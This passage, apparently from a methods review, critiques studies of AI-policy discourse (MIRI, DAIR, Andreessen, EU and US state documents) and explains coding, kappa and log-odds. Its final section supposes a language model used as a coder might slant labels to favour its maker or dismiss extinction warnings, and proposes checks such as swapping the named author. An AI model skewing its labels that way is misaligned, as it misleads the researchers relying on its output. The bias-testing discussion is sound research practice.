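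The comparison treats both organisations as having an ideology, which is fairer than finding one only in your opponents. But looking for existential risk in one organisation's text and ongoing harm in the other's partly determines the result, because it brings out a contrast and makes points of agreement, such as support for watermarks on synthetic media, harder to see. The letter also cannot provide enough evidence for the label "longtermist", since people can fear extinction for the sake of those now living. Ferri and Gloerich call for more research on how longtermism affects vulnerable people. It would be equally worth asking whether concentrating on present harms leaves anyone exposed.

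Simeone's earlier study, *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (2022), has a similar limit. Simeone closely reads Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who disagree about long-term AI, to show how their narrative choices shape ideas of urgency, risk and harm. With only one writer on each side, it is hard to tell whether a habit is typical of a school of thought or just of that writer.

### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

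Westerstrand and colleagues tried to do more than describe a difference. They wanted to establish whether warnings of extinction are legitimate arguments at all, and took their standard from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his theory, people can talk in order to understand each other, or they can talk strategically and get their way by something other than the better argument, such as bargaining or a hidden agenda. Someone who is trying to reach understanding has to pass three tests:

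- Truth: what the speaker presupposes about the world is correct.
- Truthfulness: the speaker means it.
- Rightness: what the speaker says fits the norms that apply.

They applied the tests to the claim that AI that surpasses human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause extinction if nobody controls it. Their examples included the two open letters of 2023, Sam Altman's statements and a United Nations speech by Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister. They judged that the claim fails all three tests.

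The truth test depends on whether machines could ever be more intelligent than people. Westerstrand and colleagues trace the idea that they could to reductionism, the belief that physical processes can explain everything, including minds. They draw on Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who argue that reductionists wrongly credit the brain with things that only a whole living person does, such as seeing and knowing. On this view, intelligence comes from living among other people, and a language model only calculates which words tend to go together. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the idea of a machine with greater cognitive abilities than ours "has been shown to contain illogicalities", and that AI can't pose an existential risk by itself "any more than any other material object".

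Even if Westerstrand and colleagues are right about minds, their objection has the same problem as the parrot argument, because the warning only assumes a machine that gets difficult things done. Their mistake is to write "consciousness/intelligence" as if the two were one thing. They ask the reader to try explaining the 2008 financial crisis in terms of atoms. Nobody could explain it that way, but people still lost their homes because of it.

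Westerstrand and colleagues published their paper in March 2024, before models began to complete day-long tasks and solve long-open mathematical problems. Those results don't prove that AI will surpass people at everything, or that it would be dangerous if it did. But AI has already surpassed people at some demanding mental work, so it is very hard to keep calling the idea illogical. If a defender replied that proving theorems isn't intelligence, the test would be about the meaning of a word, and MIRI could give up the word "intelligence" without weakening its case. Westerstrand and colleagues did acknowledge that research on intelligence was likely to develop.

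For the truthfulness test, Westerstrand and colleagues point out that the people who warn of extinction often stand to gain from it. Altman runs a company whose mission is to build the technology he warns about. OpenAI called for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. The researchers admit that they can't know what speakers are thinking, that some are probably sincere, and that they haven't examined every public statement. Their conclusion still refers to the "untruthfulness of the proponents", although they add that nobody can easily tell which of them are ignorant and which are acting strategically.

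Having a reason to exaggerate doesn't show that someone is insincere. The test is useful when it compares someone's words with something on the record. Dowden cited the hundreds of people who had signed the extinction statement as an "expert consensus", and Westerstrand and colleagues rightly object that many experts disagree. You can check whether there was a consensus without knowing what Dowden believed. The lobbying is relevant too, although a company can sincerely want regulation and dislike a particular draft.

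*WPR and “intentionality”* explains that Bacchi's method studies what people are able to say at a given time, whatever any speaker intended, so a reader doesn't have to work out motives. This is sensible for press releases, which several people usually write together. But the method can't distinguish a worried minister from a cynical one, and Bacchi accepts that questions remain about how particular people influence policy and manipulate legal processes.

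The rightness test is the loosest. Westerstrand and colleagues argue that the warnings depend on Western liberal ideas and on longtermism, which has utilitarian roots, so people elsewhere have good reason to reject them. But people who reject utilitarianism can still want to prevent human extinction. Westerstrand and colleagues also change the test partway through, first asking whether the warnings fit Western norms and then arguing that the Western idea of individual freedom is itself unjustified. Hardly any European political argument could pass that second test, and neither could their own appeal to justice and fairness.

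### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev base their study on the sociotechnical imaginary, a term from Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the politics of science. She defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to deliver. The idea is useful because a government can fund and regulate towards a future it has never argued for. Oldenburg and Papyshev turned the idea into questions on four subjects and used them to analyze one text from each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's 2022 research philosophy.

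| Subject | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | AI wipes out humanity | Growth brings abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Society and its values | Everyone loses in the end; survival matters most | Entrepreneurs drive progress; ambition and risk-taking matter | Communities lead research and get paid for it; care and justice matter |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research from people | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political, and not building it can be right |
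| What is inevitable, and who can change it | Catastrophe, unless governments cooperate worldwide | Prosperity, provided that governments stay out of the way | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future of AI as already settled. The last row of the table hardly supports this. Each entry has an "unless" or a "provided that", and a warning that something will happen unless we act implies that the future is not settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev partly accept this, since they note that MIRI still sees a chance to intervene and that DAIR believes in collective action. Their evidence better supports a narrower criticism, that each text offers one way out and treats the others as useless or harmful.

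The choice of texts is also a problem. DAIR's document explains how its staff should do research, while MIRI's argues about extinction, so some of the differences probably come from the kind of document. A single manifesto can't show that a vision is collectively held or built into institutions, as Jasanoff's definition requires. The definition also concerns desirable futures, but MIRI mostly describes one it fears.

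Oldenburg and Papyshev then find deterministic thinking in the policies of the EU, Britain, the US, Brazil, Russia and China. The AI Act, for example, relies on officials to identify risks in advance, as if those risks would stay the same in every setting. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and their own literature review suggests that the manifestos may have had little influence. Bareis and Katzenbach had already found in 2022 that official strategies in China, the US, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. Andreessen published his manifesto in 2023, and *The Problem* came out in 2025. Older versions of the same ideas could have influenced officials, but governments may also just call something inevitable when they want money for it.

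Their alternative is a "pragmatic" approach in which governments run trials, record what AI systems do and adjust the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev consider the objection that a catastrophe might leave nobody to do the adjusting. They answer that nuclear regulators learned from accidents and near misses, but concede that they can't settle whether the comparison holds for AI. Their approach depends on that comparison, so it also makes an assumption about the future. If MIRI is right that there will be only one chance, waiting to observe the outcome would be disastrous.

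### Making a reading easier to check

An analyst who picks only three texts can usually find three that fit the argument. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) reduces this problem by explaining its choice of texts. It covers 31 English-language texts by prominent technology commentators, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release, and lists them all in an appendix. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who expected catastrophe and five by critics of both, and three presented several views. The researchers still picked the texts by hand, but anyone who doubts the selection can add ten more and check whether the findings hold.

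They also checked technical claims against AI research, which separates what a writer assumes from whether the assumption is true. For example, they dispute the idea that chatbots learn as people do by pointing out that models like ChatGPT don't update themselves from conversations. Such checks go out of date quickly and need repeating.

Pham and Davies (2024) apply Bacchi's questions to a longer list of documents in *What problems is the AI act solving?*. They started from the AI Act's risk tiers and worked backwards through policy papers that the European Commission and its expert group had published between April 2018 and April 2021, reading them several times. They found that the Commission was trying to solve two problems, Europe's need for AI to be productive and the threat some AI posed to people's rights. Sorting AI by risk let the Commission address both by restricting some uses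 and encouraging the rest. The British press release combines security and growth in much the same way, which suggests that the pairing is not particular to one minister. Pham and Davies also questioned their own position, and acknowledged that by reading only policy documents they had left out companies, the media and campaigners.

Self-criticism of this kind has limits, since people are bad at noticing what they take for granted. Giving the same text to someone with opposite views, or applying the same test to your own side, would be more reliable. Westerstrand and colleagues could have applied Habermas's tests to DAIR's reply to the pause letter, including the truth test to its description of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. They would presumably not have accepted DAIR's grants as evidence that Gebru didn't mean what she wrote, which is a good reason not to accept Altman's job as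 evidence about his sincerity.

Showing that a text changed a policy takes evidence from outside the text. Iluobe and Selvan warn that national strategies often contain visionary language that goes beyond what governments can soon carry out, and the same is surely true of press releases. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes a study that combined 49 policy documents with interviews. The researchers separated obligations from intentions and recorded each document's date and legal force. They also compared the groups named in the documents with membership lists, lists of people who testified, and interviewees' accounts of who had influence. A government can mention "affected communities" throughout a document without inviting any of them to a meeting, and a reader can't tell this from the document alone.

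For the Munich announcement, the equivalent would be to ask who wrote the sentence about bias and who approved it. If an earlier draft showed that an official had included bias in the institute's work and somebody had crossed it out, that would be stronger evidence than any reading of the published version.

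## Coding large collections of policy texts

Nobody can learn how common an assumption is from three manifestos, however closely they read them. To find out, researchers code a larger collection, which means giving each passage a label from a fixed list and then counting the labels. They usually work in this order:

1. Choose the collection, with a rule for what gets in.
2. Write a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples of what counts.
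3. Label the texts.
4. Have a second person label some of the same texts, and measure how often the two agree.
5. Compare groups, such as companies and unions.

### Choosing the texts

Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act in *Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law*. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that he found disputes over what AI is and how it relates to society, politics and law; whether law can or should steer technology; and how far law should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different groups described their concerns differently, and they disagreed with lawmakers about the best form of legal oversight.

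Responses to a draft law suit this kind of comparison because everyone is commenting on the same text. But they come only from people who knew about the draft and had time to answer it. Careful coding cannot add the views of everyone else, such as the future tenants who could not comment on Colorado's rules.

*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) covers the EU's approach from 2019 to 2025, including the voluntary code for model developers. That code did not exist when Bakiner's respondents wrote, so a difference between the two studies' findings could come from changes in the rules rather than in ideology.

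### Counting a word

The quickest way to compare two groups' texts is to count words, which requires no codebook. Suppose one group uses the word "risk" 120 times in 10,000 words and another uses it 40 times in 10,000. The odds that a given word is "risk" are 120 to 9,880 for the first group and 40 to 9,960 for the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3, whose natural logarithm is about 1.1. Researchers use this log-odds ratio because it is symmetrical, so equal use gives 0 and swapping the groups changes 1.1 to −1.1.

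A computer that counts "risk" treats "the risk of falling behind" the same as "the risk of extinction", and by that count the first group seems more worried about AI. If 90 of the first group's 120 uses are about falling behind and none of the second group's 40 are, the first group mentions dangers from AI only 30 times. The log-odds ratio then drops to about −0.3, and the second group seems more worried.

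All 120 uses could also come from one long document. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, which identifies the distinctive words in 91 policies sorted into five areas. They kept a word only if it appeared in at least 30 per cent of an area's documents. "Risk", "security" and "incident" were distinctive of safety policies, and "individual", "consumer" and "employment" of policies on civil and human rights. This fits Kaminski's point that talk of risk concerns populations more than individuals. However, the researchers had decided beforehand which policies were about safety, so the words partly reflect their own idea of what safety covers.

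### Agreeing on a label

People who read each passage in context won't confuse the risk of falling behind with the risk of extinction, but they have to decide what counts as a mention. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counted only explicit mentions of a risk, challenge or concern. "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted, but "data privacy is important" did not. The rule is clear, but it favours officials who write in the vocabulary of risk, since a committee could stress the importance of privacy for ten pages without being counted as mentioning it.

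Two people can also apply the same codebook differently. Suppose each labels the same 100 paragraphs and they agree on 80. Each marks 60 as "future catastrophe", but only 50 of those are the same paragraphs. If each had picked 60 paragraphs at random, the chance of both marking a given paragraph would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance of neither marking it would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They would therefore agree on about 52 paragraphs by chance.

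Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, shows how much of the remaining gap the coders closed:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. By a common rule of thumb, 0.58 is moderate.

The correction for chance matters most when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark ten of 100 paragraphs as "future catastrophe" but never mark the same one. They still agree on the 80 paragraphs that both left unmarked. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is about −0.1. Loss of control is a rare subject in policy documents, so 80 per cent agreement about it could mean that the coders never found it in the same paragraph.

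A high kappa shows only that two coders understand the codebook in the same way. If both think warnings of extinction are fantasy, they may agree perfectly by labelling them all "speculation". Agreement is stronger evidence for the labels when one coder sympathises with MIRI and the other with DAIR.

### Eighteen state committees

Migineishvili and colleagues compared the risks that American state governments mention with those that researchers mention. They found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of those had published reports. They drafted a codebook from seven randomly chosen reports, each read by two or three people. One researcher then applied it to all 18 and presented the results to the others, but they report no kappa to measure agreement between coders.

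The researchers' side of the comparison comes from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 documents. The table shows how many documents in each collection mention a risk at least once.

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
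| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Systems that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The committees seem closest to the present-harm framing, except that few of them mention concentrated power. The zero in the top row is striking only in comparison with the repository. As Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge, the repository's documents were chosen because they classify risks, so they naturally mention more of them than a committee would. Other official documents are a fairer baseline. One in 18 of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. At that rate, about one state report should have mentioned it, so finding none is unremarkable.

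The committees were more interested in AI's benefits than in its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks 21. For agriculture, no committee mentioned any risk. New Jersey's committee used the growth framing when it warned that "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay". Of the 35 outsiders who informed that committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. The choice of outsiders may have shaped the report, or the committee may have invited companies because it already wanted growth.

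### Scoring a bill

Carvão and colleagues built a tool that scores an AI policy on five scales: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts and wrote 31 items, each with a weight. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25 per cent of the safety score, and whistleblower protections 10 per cent. The software cuts a policy into overlapping passages of 200 words and converts each passage and each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar each passage is to each item, and the closest passage sets the item's score.

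The researchers acknowledge that the weights are value judgements, and they published their code so that others can change the weights. But the experts found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the interviews mostly tested the items.

The scores show whether a policy covers a subject, not what the policy does about it. A bill that bans discriminatory hiring software and a bill that exempts such software from discrimination law could get similar scores for civil rights. Simpler software has the same problem with the phrase "risk of falling behind".

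The scales also overlap. The 20 policies that the researchers chose as models of safety averaged 53.3 on the safety scale and 54.7 on national security. They treat the overlap as a finding, because a cybersecurity law serves both goals. That is partly right, but most of the similarity scores fell between 40 and 65, and they concede that their method can compress the range of scores. They found the same overlap when they ran the tool on 883 American documents from the AGORA database. A tool that can barely separate safety from national security would be little help in judging whether Britain changed its priorities when it renamed its AI Safety Institute.

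### Reading the public and asking the professionals

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined text analysis with conversations. They gathered 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts, and used software to group words that appear in similar contexts. They labelled the groups themselves. The one they called "Existential Risk" contains "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". A post by someone who expects paradise could match this group about as well as one by someone who expects doom, so counting the matching posts would not show which view was more common.

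They used the word groups as prompts in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. From both sources they identified three debates:

- Method: whether people should build AI from experts' rules or let abilities emerge from more data and computing power
- Mind: whether an AI system is a tool or something like a coworker
- Morality: whether to slow AI down or speed it up

The interviews also showed how people use these ideas to avoid blame. A salesman of customer service tools said in 2021 that nobody was fully accountable for AI systems. Two years later he said that a computer was only as biased as its data. When the interviewer asked about trade-offs between values, people consistently left the decision to somebody else. Those who talked about morality tended to stress only AI's benefits or only its risks.

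One researcher coded all the interviews. Anthis and colleagues defend this as normal in sociology, and caution that requiring coders to agree can lead researchers to treat interpretation as measurement. The defence works if the aim is to discover which ideas people use, since an idea one coder finds is still there if a second coder misses it. It is weaker when they write that "many" or "most" participants held a view, because those are counts. The participants also came from LinkedIn events about AI, which probably drew few people who had left the industry in disgust.

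### When a language model does the coding

Language models can label documents much faster than people can, and Koçak and colleagues used several to extract premises from podcast interviews. But if a researcher asks a model only for its judgment of a document, nobody can check how the model reached it.

*Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (Vasileiou and Derendiaeva, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. The paper examines 100 texts on disaster planning in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, looking for officials who promise participation while keeping control, a pattern that also matters in AI policy. The model picks out the arguments in each text. Word lists then sort them into a deliberative frame, in which communities share in decisions, and a managerial frame, in which authorities carry out procedures, with the model classifying the close cases. Fixed rules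 then connect the arguments. If one argument describes a community making decisions and another describes an agency informing or educating the public, the rules mark the second as weakening the first.

In their codebook, they instruct the model to look at who acts, because a text can name an authority and still be about the community. The same care would help with AI policy. New Jersey's committee wanted to "promote public engagement and inclusivity in AI to broaden access to AI technology". A coder who only counted mentions of "public engagement" would record support for participation and miss that the engagement is partly a way to get more people using AI.

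The software chose the same frame as the human coders for 86 per cent of arguments. It misclassified "Holding public meetings to satisfy federal funding requirements demonstrates community buy-in", which the human coders had labelled managerial. Each wrong frame changed an average of 4.2 later labels.

Vasileiou and Derendiaeva also tried replacing the rules with a language model, which found about 35 per cent of the connections that people had marked, compared with 75 per cent for the rules. The rules had an advantage because the researchers based them on the same theory as the human codebook and gave the model only short definitions. The test shows that the rules reproduce the researchers' reading of the texts, but not that this reading is right. The researchers chose not to publish an agreement figure, arguing that one number would hide more than it showed about a task with four layers,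 but they could have published a figure for each layer.

Their warnings apply to AI policy too. Officials could rewrite a text to score well without changing who decides, and funders or auditors who relied on the scores alone could entrench the inequalities the tool should expose. The researchers therefore insist that a person review the output, which they call evidence for discussion rather than an objective measurement. One reason for review is that their formula gives an argument a power score of 1 if a national authority acts in it, and at most 0.7 if the community does. They intend the score to reflect who holds power in the text, but a hurried official could take a higher score to mean a better argument.

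### A model's own slant

Much of the text in this debate is about AI companies, which also build the models that would do the coding. A model might label criticism of its maker as opinion, or warnings of extinction as speculation, slightly too often. Evidence that chatbots lean left on sensitive issues makes some slant plausible, but labelling paragraphs is a different task from taking sides on abortion.

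In the closest test, Carvão and colleagues gave six commercial models the same prompt and asked them to score the same policies. On the AI provisions of an American defence act, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave national security 71.3 out of 100. DeepSeek's model gave it 38.75 and gave civil rights zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safety 46. A researcher's choice of model could therefore decide whether the act seemed to be about defence alone or about safety as well. These differences need not be political, since the models may just use the scale differently. Carvão and colleagues did not test other wordings of the prompt, and AI companies have since released newer models.

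A small bias in a model's coding can produce a large false finding. Suppose a researcher has a model code 1,000 paragraphs by companies and 1,000 by campaigners, and careful people would mark 300 in each set as "future catastrophe". The model misses 100 of the companies' 300 and codes every other paragraph correctly. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, which would please most researchers. But its results show companies warning of catastrophe a third less often than campaigners, when the two groups do so equally often.

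Researchers can check whether a model makes more errors on some groups' texts by having people code a random sample from each group without seeing the model's labels, then reporting the errors for each group separately. The sample needs extra paragraphs with rare labels, or it may contain too few warnings about loss of control to test how well the model codes them. Using models from two companies also helps, though they may make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

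An easier check is to change the author named on a paragraph. The model labels the same warning about loss of control twice, once with MIRI as the author and once with OpenAI. If the label changes from "future catastrophe" to "marketing", the author's name caused the change. Human coders should take the same test, since they may also trust MIRI more than OpenAI.
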